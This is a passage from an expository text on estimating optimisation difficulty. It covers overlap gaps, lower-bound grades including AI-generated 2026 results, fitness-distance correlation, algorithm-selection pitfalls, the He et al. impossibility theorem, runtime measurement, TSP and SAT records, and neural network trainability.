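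These results don't cover every algorithm. Random 3-XORSAT puzzles with between about 82 and 92 lamps per 100 switches have clustered solutions, yet Gaussian elimination solves them. Elimination isn't stable, since changing one equation can change the whole solution. Researchers could treat this as an exception that depended on algebra until 2024, when *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*, by Shuangping Li and Tselil Schramm, showed that the problem of finding the shortest path between two points in a random network also has the gap. Near-shortest paths form separate clusters, but standard methods still find the shortest one in polynomial time.

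Clustering among *most* solutions is even weaker evidence of hardness. For a toy neural network whose weights are all +1 or −1, Abbe, Li and Sly proved in 2021 that a fast method can find solutions in a rare, well-connected cluster even though nearly all solutions are isolated. An overlap gap is a good reason to expect local search and similar methods to stall, but it doesn't establish that every fast method will. The gap is informative only if the function resembles a random draw from the class.

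### Three grades of lower bound

Some lower bounds are proved, some hold if a conjecture is true, and some are believed only because nobody has found a faster method. Events in 2026 tested lower bounds of all three kinds.

| Grade | Examples at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proved outright | Queries needed to find a needle; additions and multiplications needed for the permanent |
| Proved if P ≠ NP | No fast method for SAT, or for 87.6% in MAX-3SAT |
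| Merely believed | No fast method for more than half the best independent set in large random networks |

One belief of the third grade turned out to be false. In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method that multiplies two n-bit numbers in about n log n steps, and Harvey noted in October 2026 that many had believed this bound to be the best possible. That month OpenAI published an AI-generated method that takes about n × (log n)^(1−κ) steps, with κ = 2^(−82). According to Computational Complexity, open-source contributors verified a version in Lean and raised κ to 2^(−14.38). For numbers a billion bits long, that would save about 0.016% of the steps, ignoring constants, which is too little to make the method useful for multiplying.

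For the Fourier transform, OpenAI's October method was also only slightly faster than n log n. Seven weeks later, the company had a much faster method and a matching lower bound, which together replaced the old belief that n log n was optimal with a theorem about linear circuits.

Beliefs about what is *easy* can be wrong too. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes n³ multiplications. Many researchers expected the exponent could be lowered to 2 or arbitrarily close to it. OpenAI lowered it from about 2.371 to 2.25 in October, then proved in November that no method restricted to arithmetic can go lower. Any such method needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, which is 2.8 million for n = 1,000, compared with a billion for the school method. The bound doesn't cover methods that manipulate the individual bits of the numbers. Aaronson (2026) had expected any proof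 of an exponent above 2 to be almost as difficult as proving P ≠ NP (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*).

Factoring large numbers also belongs in the third grade, though textbooks often use it as the standard example of a hard problem. Nobody has shown it to be NP-hard. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that in early December 2026 the US government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography after unspecified advances. It would therefore be unwise to base an estimate of difficulty on factoring.

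Conditional bounds are only as good as their conjectures. The *exponential-time hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with a method whose running time has an exponent of order

n × log log n / √(log n)

which eventually falls below cn for every c. "Eventually" is a long way off. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, the exponent for a million variables is still 0.97n. Earlier methods take about 1.31^n steps, or 2^(0.39n), so by this reckoning the new one overtakes them only when n is around 10^168. Fortnow predicts that it will never beat the standard method in practical SAT solvers. Nor does it speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating tours into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

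Many lower bounds relied on the hypothesis, including the claim that finding a group of k mutual acquaintances among n people takes a number of steps that grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of k. Without the hypothesis, that claim moves from the second grade to the third, though it could still be true.

Two more conjectures were disproved the same month. One was that *3SUM*, the task of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, needs about n² steps. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a method, based on an idea from an Anthropic model, that takes about n^1.9992. On a million numbers it would save about 1%, again ignoring constants. Their paper also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points from 3 to 2.9995.

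William Gasarch, who writes Computational Complexity with Fortnow, had drafted a comparison of these conjectures two years earlier. 3SUM and shortest paths each had only 15 to 20 known equivalents, and neither had a theorem like Cook and Levin's that tied it to a vast range of other problems. Considering how many problems are tied to a conjecture is a sensible way to weigh it, and far more are tied to P ≠ NP. P ≠ NP is also a coarser claim, which no number of tiny improvements would refute. The conjectures that were refuted in October specified a growth rate closely, so a tiny improvement was enough to refute two of them.

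### From a conjecture to a theorem

The clearest example of a result moving up to the first grade is *VP ≠ VNP*. Leslie Valiant conjectured it in the late 1970s, and Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof on 23 November 2026. It concerns two ways of reducing a square table of numbers to one number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For larger tables, both have one term for every way of choosing entries so that there is exactly one in each row and column. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and each entry is 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give everyone a different job they can do.

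The determinant's minus signs allow so much cancellation that computing it takes only polynomially many additions and multiplications. The new theorem shows that the permanent needs more than any polynomial number. Anthropic's lower bound, as given in Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), is exponential in (log n)^(4/3), and OpenAI's is exponential in (log n)^(5/4). Both bounds are far below the roughly 2^n steps that the best known method takes. For a table with 1,000 rows, Anthropic's bound is about three million operations if the hidden constant is 1, while 2^1,000 has 302 digits. Both proofs have versions checked in Lean.

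VP ≠ VNP resembles P ≠ NP but doesn't imply it, because a program that can inspect bits may do things that additions and multiplications can't. Computational Complexity illustrates how different the two settings are. Deciding whether a logical formula is ever true is NP-hard, but random numbers make it easy to decide whether an arithmetic formula of moderate degree is ever non-zero. If the formula has degree 100 and isn't always zero, plugging in whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to 10,000 gives zero at most 1% of the time, so a few trials will almost certainly give a non-zero value.

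P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believes P ≠ NP and doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime, by people or machines. A proof would have to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including ones that don't search. Nobody can yet rule out methods like the imaginary one that Computational Complexity (2026) described in June, which detects a group of mutual acquaintances from a pattern in the eigenvalues of the network's matrix.

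Aaronson is more open to an early proof that P ≠ NP. His confidence that the statement is true fell from 97% to 95% when the exponential-time hypothesis failed, and rose to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. Root.cz reports that after the matrix result he felt for the first time that a proof might not be far away.

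## Estimating difficulty from a sample or from the code

Hardness proofs cover the worst functions in a class, but an assessor often has a single function and a limited number of evaluations. The assessor can quickly estimate that function's difficulty by computing a few statistics from a sample of its values, or from its code, and comparing them with those of functions whose difficulty is known. These estimates can work well on familiar kinds of function but can be badly wrong on unfamiliar ones. A theorem from 2007 implies that no fast estimate can be reliable for every function unless common beliefs about P and NP are false.

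Most of the statistics describe a *landscape*, which consists of a search space, the function's values, and a rule that defines which inputs are neighbours. For a machine with on/off switches, two settings are usually neighbours if they differ in one switch.

### Value and distance

Jones and Forrest (1995), in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed checking whether a function's values rise as the optimiser gets closer to the maximum. People who study evolutionary algorithms call a function's value "fitness", so the statistic is the *fitness-distance correlation*, or FDC. An assessor draws a random sample of settings, evaluates each one, and counts the switches on which it differs from the nearest maximum. The statistic is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of numbers:

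FDC = C / (σ_F × σ_D)

Here C is the covariance of the values and distances, and σ_F and σ_D are their standard deviations.

The best possible FDC is −1, where the value rises steadily as the distance falls. Jones classed functions as straightforward if the FDC is −0.15 or lower, misleading if it is 0.15 or higher, and difficult if it is in between. These thresholds came from experiments, not theory.

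Three functions of ten switches, each calculated over all 1,024 settings, fall into the three classes:

- For OneMax, the value is ten minus the distance, so the FDC is exactly −1.
- For a trap function whose secret maximum is "all off", the value rises with the distance everywhere except at the maximum itself. The FDC is 0.93.
- For a needle function of n switches, the formula gives −√(n/(2^n − 1)). This is −0.10 for ten switches and about −10^(−14) for a hundred.

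A sample can't reproduce the last figure. With a hundred switches, a random sample almost certainly misses the needle, so every sampled value is 0 and the correlation is undefined.

The assessor also has to know where the global maxima are to calculate the distances, as Poli (2007) acknowledges in *On the Effects of Bit-Wise Neutrality on Fitness Distance Correlation*. That limits the fitness distance correlation (FDC) to functions someone has already solved. The assessor can use the best setting found so far instead, but the result then describes the surroundings of a setting that may be only a local maximum.

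FDC can also be near zero when fitness and distance are clearly related. *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis* (Altenberg, 1997) describes a function where the correlation is 1 in half of the search space and −1 in the other half, so the two cancel out. A scatter plot of values against distances shows an X, which is why Jones recommended looking at the plot.

Altenberg then constructed a function for which the plot is also uninformative. The fewer places in a string of n bits where a 0 stands next to a 1, the higher the function's value. Inverting every bit leaves the number of such places the same but turns a distance of r into n − r, so the correlation is almost zero. After Altenberg rescaled the values, the plot showed no useful pattern either. Yet a genetic algorithm optimised the function easily using only *crossover*, which cuts two strings at the same place and swaps their ends.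 With 32 bits, it found the maximum in 93% of 200 runs. The successful runs took 164,000 evaluations on average, compared with about two billion for random guessing.

The FDC failed here because it measured distance in single-bit flips, while the algorithm moved by crossover. When Altenberg measured distance in crossovers instead, the FDC correctly indicated that the function was easy. Poli considers the known counterexamples "rather artificial", which is true of this one, but someone assessing a black box can't tell whether the function inside is artificial.

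### Ruggedness

*Autocorrelation* measures how smooth a landscape is, and it doesn't require a known maximum. The assessor starts at a random setting, flips one random switch at a time, and records the value at each step. The correlation between each value and the next is close to 1 on a smooth landscape and close to 0 on a rugged one.

The standard example is the *NK landscape*, a type of random function that the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study evolution. Each of N switches contributes a number that depends on its own position and the positions of K other switches. Each combination of these positions has its own random number, and the function's value is the average of the N contributions.

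Flipping one switch replaces its own contribution and, on average, those of K others with new random numbers. The remaining N − K − 1 contributions stay the same, so the correlation between neighbours is

ρ = 1 − (K + 1)/N

For N = 100, the correlation ρ after one step is 0.97 when K = 2 and 0.79 when K = 20. After s steps it is about ρ^s. The *correlation length*, −1/ln ρ, is the number of steps the correlation takes to fall to about 0.37, which is 33 for K = 2 and 4 for K = 20. When K = 99, every flip replaces all the contributions, so a setting's value gives no information about its neighbours' values.

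Smoothness alone doesn't make a function easy, because the values may rise away from the maximum. With 100 switches, OneMax and the trap function both have an autocorrelation of 0.98, since nearly every flip changes the value by one and a random walk almost never reaches the trap's secret maximum. *Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) notes that the FDC detects this kind of deception, while the ratio of K to N does not.

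Autocorrelation also does not reflect which switches affect one another. The formula for ρ is the same whether each switch depends on the K switches next to it in a row or on K switches anywhere. In the first case, a program can find the maximum quickly when K is small by working along the row and remembering the best total for each combination of settings of the last K switches. In the second, finding the maximum is NP-hard even for K = 2.

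### Predicting which solver will do best

Current practice combines dozens of statistics. According to *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), most landscape measures from the 1990s required information that a black box doesn't provide. *Exploratory landscape analysis* (2011) uses only sampled inputs and their values. Its statistics include how well a straight line or a quadratic curve fits the sample, how the values are distributed, and whether the best inputs lie close together. Researchers run several solvers on a set of functions, then train a machine-learning model to predict from these statistics which solver will do best on a new function.

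Most studies train and test these models on the BBOB suite, a set of 24 artificial functions. Researchers make many versions of each function by shifting or rotating it. The results depend heavily on whether the test set contains new versions of functions used in training or entirely different functions.

Petelin (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, had models rank five solvers and measured the share of pairs they put in the wrong order. On new versions of functions seen in training, random ranking got 50% of pairs wrong, always giving the average ranking got about 30% wrong, and a model with landscape features got 10% wrong. A model given only the function's number in the suite got 5% wrong, and one given deliberately crude features, such as the average sine of the sampled values, got 13% wrong. The models had probably learned to recognise the suite's 24 functions.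 When Petelin left a function out of the training data entirely, none of the models did noticeably better than the average ranking.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, exposed this problem in another way. They used two solvers that respond only to the order of a function's values, so stretching the scale without changing the order affects neither solver. They trained a model to predict how likely one solver was to beat the other, using 59 features calculated from 500 sampled inputs. They scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. The model scored 0.85 on new versions of functions it was trained on, but only 0.23 after the stretching. When they calculated the features from ranks instead of values, the score was 0.66 both before and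 after. On functions missing from the training data, the median score was at most −0.16 with either set of features.

Models that choose a solver have had mixed results on real problems. Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, trained such models on one of four collections of problems and tested them on the others. Two collections were artificial, including BBOB, and the other two came from planning robot movements and drone flights. The models often did no better than a simple rule that always picks the solver with the best average in training. Those trained on BBOB had mostly learned this rule, since with six variables they chose one solver 90% of the time. But with six variables, models trained on the other artificial collection did much better than the rule on drone flights, though only when the features used unscaled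 data. Models trained on a mixture of all four collections also beat the rule.

Sampling uses up evaluations that a solver could have used. In *On the Influence of the Feature Computation Budget on Per-Instance Algorithm Selection*, van der Blom and Vermetten (2026) compared 1,440 combinations of problems, solvers and budgets. In most of them, choosing a solver for each function worked better than using the single best solver for every function, even when sampling took a quarter of the evaluations. However, the test functions came from the same families as the training functions. On one family, choosing among 22 solvers did consistently worse than using the best one for every function.

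*Local optima networks* describe the large-scale structure of a landscape. Each point is a local maximum, and an arrow leads from one maximum to another if a random push away from the first, followed by local search, can end at the second. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (Mizuta, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) used features of these networks to predict how often two evolutionary solvers succeed, with an R² between 0.64 and 0.94. One feature was the share of local maxima from which the most likely improving moves lead to the global maximum.

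These scores are impressive, but all the landscapes consisted of bell-shaped peaks, and their formulas gave the positions of the maxima. For most functions, building the network takes many local searches, and several of the features require the global maximum, so computing them may involve most of the work of optimising the function.

### Measuring the code

Gallagher and Malan (2026), in *A New Approach to Characterising Optimisation Problems Using Programmatic Representation*, estimate difficulty from a function's source code, without any evaluations. Their main measure is *Halstead volume*, which comes from software engineering:

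V = N × log2(η)

N is the number of symbols in the code, such as names, numbers and operators, and η is the number of different ones. A short Python program that sums the squares of its inputs has 21 symbols, 15 of them different, so its volume is 21 × log2(15), or about 82. The *entropy* version gives each symbol a weight that depends on how often it occurs, which lowers the total to 79. The two measures agree closely across the 24 BBOB functions.

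The volumes of the functions' C code span a narrow range. Twenty of the 24 lie between 208 and 767, and the other four between 1,541 and 2,838. The sum of squares has the lowest volume, as one would hope. But a function with 101 peaks has the same volume as one with 21, because the number of peaks is a parameter. The number of variables is also a parameter, so it doesn't affect the volume either.

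Gallagher and Malan compared the volumes with the average scores of five solvers. Functions with longer code tended to be harder, with a rank correlation between volume and score of −0.37 for two variables and −0.50 for five. The relationship is weak to moderate and can fail on individual functions. For example, rotating one function leaves its volume at 437 but, with five variables, lowers one solver's score from 0.95 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

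A needle function is an extreme case. Its Python code, "def f(x): return x == s", where s is the secret setting, has ten symbols, nine of them different. This gives it a volume of about 32, compared with 82 for the sum of squares, yet the needle function is far harder to optimise if the optimiser can't read s.

Code length is best used as one clue among several. It takes almost no effort to calculate, but it is unreliable for comparing functions written by different programmers, because their coding styles affect the length.

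### What random samples miss

Estimates from samples have two kinds of error. The first is chance. If a function's true FDC is 0, a sample of 100 settings will give an estimate outside −0.15 to 0.15 about 13% of the time, and the assessor will wrongly class the function as straightforward or misleading. With 1,000 settings this almost never happens.

The second kind of error persists in much larger samples, because the settings that make a function hard can be too rare to appear in them. For example, the Jump function with 100 switches and k = 20 is OneMax with some values hidden, and only about three settings in ten billion have a hidden value. A million random settings would almost certainly include none of these, so the sample would look exactly like one from OneMax, with an FDC of −1. But the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm takes about a thousand evaluations on OneMax and more than 10^40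 on this function.

In 2001, Thomas Jansen gave examples of functions that have the same statistics, although a simple evolutionary algorithm needs polynomial time for some and exponential time for others. A year earlier, Bart Naudts and Leila Kallel had compared several measures, including the FDC, with the performance of a genetic algorithm. They found that estimates from random samples could be completely unreliable. They also found functions that are easy for *steepest ascent*, which always moves to the best neighbour, but for which all the measures they studied give misleading results.

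Calculating the statistics exactly is impractical. As He and colleagues point out, it usually takes exponential time because the search space is exponentially large. Evaluating every setting would also find the maximum, so the function would already be optimised.

### Why no fast predictor works for every function

*A Note on Problem Difficulty Measures in Black-Box Optimization* (He, Reeves and colleagues, 2007) proves that, in general, no measure, however sophisticated, can predict difficulty in polynomial time unless some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are false. This holds for approximate predictions as well as exact ones.

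The reason is that such a predictor could solve SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of on/off variables satisfies a logical formula. Suppose the predictor reads a function's formula and estimates how many evaluations the (1+1) algorithm will need to reach a maximum. The argument turns a SAT formula into a function that is either constant or almost a needle:

- Take any SAT formula and add m extra switches that don't appear in it.
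- Let the function be 1 if the original switches satisfy the formula and all the extra switches are on. Otherwise, let it be 0. Writing this function down takes hardly longer than writing the formula.
- If no setting satisfies the formula, the function is 0 everywhere. Every setting is then a maximum, so the algorithm needs one evaluation.
- If some setting satisfies the formula, every maximum has all the extra switches on, so at most one setting in 2^m is a maximum. Until the algorithm finds one, all the values are 0 and it wanders at random. Its chance of success within T evaluations is at most T/2^m.

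With 100 extra switches, the algorithm therefore needs either one evaluation or at least 2^99 (about 6 × 10^29) for an even chance of success. A predictor that is always accurate to within a factor of a billion can distinguish these two cases, and so determine whether the formula has a solution. If it also runs in polynomial time, it solves SAT in polynomial time, so P = NP.

The argument fails without the extra switches, because a formula that has a solution could then still give an easy function. For example, if a formula with 100 switches requires only that the first one is on, the (1+1) algorithm needs about 51 evaluations on average. A predictor that may be wrong by a factor of a billion couldn't distinguish 51 evaluations from one evaluation.

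Suppose a predictor uses random numbers and, on every function, is wrong in at most a third of its runs. Taking the majority answer from a hundred runs reduces the chance of error to less than one in a thousand. SAT and every other problem in NP would then belong to *BPP*, the class of yes-no questions that a randomised method can answer in polynomial time with a small chance of error. This result is sometimes summarised as BPP = NP, but the argument shows only that BPP would contain NP. Most theorists believe that BPP equals P, so they consider this about as unlikely as P = NP.

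The limit on predictors that only sample the function doesn't depend on any conjecture. A million random evaluations of the function above would almost certainly all return 0, whether or not the formula has a solution. The theorem matters more for predictors that read the code, because it applies to every fast method of analysing the code, including methods not yet invented.

### What remains possible

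The theorem rules out only predictors that are fast, reliable and fully general. A predictor can be both fast and reliable on a restricted class of functions, even if some of them are very hard to optimise. For example, an assessor who knows that a formula describes a Jump function with 100 switches can predict how long the (1+1) algorithm will take by reading k from the formula.

The theorem also allows a predictor that fails only on functions the assessor rarely meets. A firm that tunes similar machines every week can train a model on its own records, and good results on new versions of familiar functions are then relevant evidence. Before relying on the model, the firm should test it on a type of machine not in the training data and compare it with always using the best single solver. If the solvers respond only to the order of the function values, the firm should also check that stretching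 the scale of those values doesn't change the predictions.

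## Testing the estimate by running optimisers

The most direct way to check an estimate of difficulty is to run optimisers on the function and record how many evaluations they need. The result depends on how the assessor sets up the test and counts failed runs.

Before the first run, the assessor should write down the targets, the budget for each run and the list of optimisers. Several targets are better than one, because an optimiser may quickly get within 10% of the best known value but never get within 1%. The optimisers should work in different ways. For a machine with switches, they might be random search, hill climbing, an evolutionary algorithm and, if the formula is available, an exact solver. Failure by all of these is much better evidence of difficulty than four failures of one evolutionary algorithm with different settings. An optimiser that gets stuck should restart from a new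 random point, so that one unlucky start doesn't use up the whole budget.

### Counting the failed runs

Suppose an optimiser gets 20 runs of at most 10,000 evaluations each, and five of them reach the target after 4,000 evaluations on average. Reporting 4,000 would ignore the 15 failures. The *expected running time* includes them:

expected running time = all evaluations spent / number of successes

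The five successful runs used 20,000 evaluations in total, and the 15 failures used 150,000. The expected running time is therefore 170,000/5 = 34,000 evaluations. This is the average number of evaluations needed if the run is repeated, with the same cap, until it succeeds. If a quarter of runs succeed, three failures come before the first success on average. Those failures use 30,000 evaluations, and the successful run adds 4,000.

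The figure is uncertain because five successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 9% to 49%, which puts the expected running time between 14,000 and 110,000. If no run had succeeded, the formula would divide by zero, and the assessor could conclude only that the success rate is probably below 14% and the expected running time probably above about 60,000.

The estimate also depends on the cap. If all five successes came within 6,000 evaluations, a cap of 6,000 would have given (20,000 + 90,000)/5 = 22,000. An assessor who chooses the cap after seeing the results therefore makes the optimiser look better than it is. Choosing the cap from a separate set of runs avoids this.

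Competitions often use a simpler score called PAR-2, which counts each failure as twice the time limit. According to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, solvers in the main track get 5,000 seconds per formula, so an unsolved formula counts as 10,000 seconds. PAR-2 always gives a finite number, but it doesn't distinguish a solver that needs 5,001 seconds from one that needs far longer.

### Fitting growth with size

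To find out how difficulty grows with size n, the assessor repeats the test on functions of the same kind but different sizes, and plots the logarithm of the expected running time. Polynomial growth gives a straight line against log n, with the exponent as its slope, while exponential growth gives a straight line against n.

Over a narrow range of sizes, both plots can look straight. Suppose an optimiser needs an average of n³ evaluations for a machine with n switches, and the assessor tests machines with 20, 25 and 30 switches. The true averages are 8,000, 15,625 and 27,000 evaluations. The exponential curve 8,000 × 1.1293^(n−20) matches the first and last of these and gives about 14,700 for the middle one, which is only 6% too low. The standard deviation of the running time is often about as large as its mean, in which case the mean of 20 successful runs has a typical error of 22%. Reducing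 this error to 6% would take nearly 300 successful runs at each size. The curves are much easier to tell apart at 100 switches, where the cubic gives a million evaluations and the exponential about 135 million. At 200 switches, they give 8 million and 26 trillion.

The sizes should therefore span at least a factor of ten. The assessor should fit the curves without the largest sizes, then check which curve better predicts the results at those sizes. Even a good fit supports conclusions only about sizes close to those tested. For instance, if the advantage of OpenAI's 2026 method for 3-SAT appears only at around 10^168 variables, no test could reveal it.

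The best-fitting curve may grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. In 2014 Holger Hoos and Thomas Stützle studied Concorde, the leading exact solver for the travelling salesman problem, on sets of n random points in a square. Its median running time grew roughly like a constant raised to the power √n.

### Predicting a solver's time

Once researchers have run a solver on many instances, they can train a model to predict how long the solver will take on a new one. *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems* reviews more than a decade of work on these *empirical hardness models*. To build one, researchers describe each instance by a list of features, fit a formula that predicts the logarithm of the running time from them, and test it on instances they left out of the fitting.

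For SAT, they used 138 features, all computable in polynomial time. Some describe the size of the formula or the network linking variables that appear in the same conditions. Another is an estimate of how many cases a solver would have to search. *Probes*, which are short runs of actual solvers, are among the most useful. One probe records how many conditions a brief local search satisfies.

Random 3-SAT formulas show why one feature isn't enough. In terms of the lamp panel, puzzles with few lamps per switch almost always have a solution, and puzzles with many almost never do. The change comes at about 4.26 lamps per switch, where solvers also take longest. But on puzzles with 400 switches at this ratio, one solver's times still varied by a factor of more than 100. A model with all the features typically predicted that solver's times to within a factor of about 3.6 at this ratio, and to within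 a factor of two on puzzles with a range of ratios.

The researchers also tried to predict whether a formula has a solution. Using only formulas with 100 variables, they trained a model that relies on the answers to two questions about each formula. At the ratio where half of all formulas have a solution, the model was right more than 65% of the time, and its accuracy showed no sign of declining on formulas with up to 600 variables. This is consistent with the theorem that rules out fast, reliable predictors, because the formulas were random and the model was often wrong.

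Similar models work for problems involving tours, auctions and industrial planning. The researchers came to prefer *random forests*, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The forests typically predicted running times to within a factor of about three for solvers with new parameter settings on new instances.

Such a model describes only existing solvers on instances like those in its training data. A random forest also never predicts a time outside the range in that data. If the longest solver run in the data took an hour, the forest will predict at most an hour for an instance that would take a year.

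### Tours and industrial formulas

Test runs provide the main evidence that NP-hardness can be a poor predictor of how hard a problem is to solve in practice. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but solvers have found the shortest tours, or tours provably very close to the shortest, for some very large instances.

| Stops | How close the best tour is to the shortest |
|---|---|
| 85,900 points from a chip-design application | Shortest possible |
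| 109,399 stars | Shortest possible |
| 250,000 stars | At most 0.00043% longer |
| 1,904,711 cities | At most 0.0471% longer |
| 2,079,471 stars | At most 0.00074% longer |
| 1,331,906,450 stars | At most 0.38% longer |

The figures for the stars come from the University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs*. Concorde produced the proofs for the 85,900 points and the 1.9 million cities. It first relaxes the problem by giving each link between two stops a value from 0 to 1, with the values at every stop adding up to two. The length of an assignment is the sum of each link's length times its value. A tour is one such assignment, with 1 for each link it uses and 0 for the rest, so the shortest assignment can't be longer than the shortest tour. Concorde then adds rules that every tour obeys but the current assignment breaks, which raises this lower bound. When new rules stop raising the bound much, it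 splits the problem into cases, such as tours that use a certain link and tours that don't.

The 85,900-point computation ran from February 2005 to April 2006 and used about 136 years of processor time, according to the University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*. The 109,399-star tour took only 127.7 days of processor time, according to the university's *hyg109399*. The team also solved a version with 119,614 stars but considers it less of a record because its points fall into two separate groups. A tour of 49,687 British pubs has fewer than half as many stops as the 109,399-star tour but took about 250 years of processor time. That is roughly 700 times as much, though the computers may have differed.

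The tour of 1.9 million cities is 7.5 million kilometres long, at most about 3,540 kilometres longer than the shortest possible tour. Yuichi Nagata shortened the record tour by 44 metres in October 2025, but the lower bound dates from 2007, according to the University of Waterloo, so the remaining gap may be due mostly to the bound. The team that computed the tour of 1.3 billion stars gives the same explanation for its 0.38% gap.

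*Complexity no Bar to AI* cites the 85,900-point and world tours to argue that people often apply worst-case theorems where their conditions don't hold. For example, someone planning deliveries can accept a route slightly longer than the shortest one, and only has to deal with one kind of map.

However, *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, 2026) constructs maps that are hard for Concorde's approach. A solver normally needs only a small fraction of the possible rules against solutions made of several separate loops. On some of the new maps, where no detour is shorter than the direct route, the number needed for n stops grows at least in proportion to 1.618^(n/2). That is about 28 billion for 100 stops, ignoring the constant. On related maps in the plane, Concorde's time grows exponentially even though the relaxation's bound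 is very close to the length of the shortest tour.

Similarly, SAT solvers can often solve formulas from hardware and software checking with hundreds of thousands of variables in seconds, but can fail on specially constructed formulas with a few hundred. Most modern solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*, which adds a new condition after each dead end so that the solver doesn't repeat the mistake. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) points out that this technique can require exponentially long proofs on the odd-and-even puzzles that Gaussian elimination solves in polynomial time.

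SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the winner of the main track at the 2026 SAT Competition solved 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. Another solver, Mallob, solved 300 formulas within 1,000 seconds each on 32 processor cores, and 301 within 200 seconds each on 800 cores. The second run had five times as much processor time per formula, yet solved only one more. If both Mallob runs used the same formulas, the unsolved ones were well beyond what Mallob could solve.

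### Training neural networks

Neural networks are another case where worst-case hardness is a poor guide to difficulty in practice. Training a network means choosing its weights, sometimes billions of them, to minimise a *loss* that measures its errors on a set of examples. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1988 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with only three units can fit a given set of examples. Yet gradient descent usually fits large networks easily. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on 50,000 images whose labels they had replaced with random ones, and the network learned every label.

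The leading explanation is that large networks have more weights than they need. Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Let e be the list of errors on the examples, and let J be the matrix of slopes that shows how much each output changes with each weight. The gradient of the loss is then Jᵀe, which gives

½ × |gradient|² = ½ × eᵀ(JJᵀ)e ≥ λ × loss

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ. This is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with μ = λ and a minimum loss of zero, so descent is fast wherever λ stays well above zero.

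If a network has fewer weights than examples, λ is always zero, because no small change to the weights can correct every possible combination of errors. With many more weights than examples, λ is usually positive at a random starting point. In a very wide network, each weight has to move only slightly to fit the examples, so λ hardly changes during training. Gradient descent then reaches zero loss without leaving the region where the condition holds. Several teams turned this argument into proofs in 2018 and 2019.

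The explanation is incomplete because the proofs generally require networks much wider than those people use, and training often changes the weights of practical networks enough to alter J substantially. The explanation is compatible with Blum and Rivest's theorem because the theorem applies to networks of a fixed size, and adding units makes the problem easier.

Gradient descent can still fail to learn the rule behind the examples. Suppose each example gives the positions of n switches, and its label is "odd" or "even" depending on how many switches in a secret group are on. This rule is a *parity function*. If every training step uses new examples, memorising old ones doesn't help, so the loss falls only if the network learns something about the group.

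Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah explained in 2017 why training stalls on parities. Any two parity functions agree on half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The gradient depends on the secret group only through the correlation between the labels and the slopes of the network's output. Because the parities are uncorrelated, the squares of these correlations for all 2^n possible groups add up to no more than the average squared slope. With 30 switches there are about a billion groups, so the part of the gradient that depends on the secret group is typically only about 1/33,000 the size of the slopes. It would take about a billion examples to distinguish this from random variation. In their experiments, a network made no visible progress with 30 switches.

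But parities are easy to learn with Gaussian elimination, which also works on the 3-XORSAT puzzles. It can usually identify the group from slightly more than 30 examples.

Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath introduced the *information exponent*, which predicts how many examples gradient training needs when the label depends on a single hidden direction in a space of d dimensions. A random starting direction has an overlap m of about 1/√d with the hidden one. The average loss falls as m grows, and near m = 0 the fall is proportional to m^k, where k is the information exponent. A larger k therefore makes the loss flatter around the starting point. If z is the input's position along the hidden direction and has a normal distribution, k is 1 for the label z, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z.

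When training uses each example only once, it needs on the order of d examples for k = 1, d log d for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for larger k, apart from logarithmic factors. With 1,000 dimensions, that is about a thousand examples for z, seven thousand for z² and a million for z³ − 3z.

Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz proposed *leap complexity* in 2023 for functions that depend on several hidden inputs. Suppose each switch is 1 or −1 and the label is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. A network can learn the first term, then use it to find the second, and then the third. Each term adds one new switch, so the leap is 1. If the label is only x₁x₂x₃, the network has to discover all three switches together, so the leap is 3. The leap thus resembles Silva's coupling width.

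Abbe and colleagues conjectured that training takes on the order of d² steps for a leap of 1 or 2 and d^L steps for a larger leap L, again apart from logarithmic factors. They proved this in special cases. With 1,000 switches, that is about a million steps for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which has a leap of 1, and a billion for x₁x₂x₃, which has a leap of 3.

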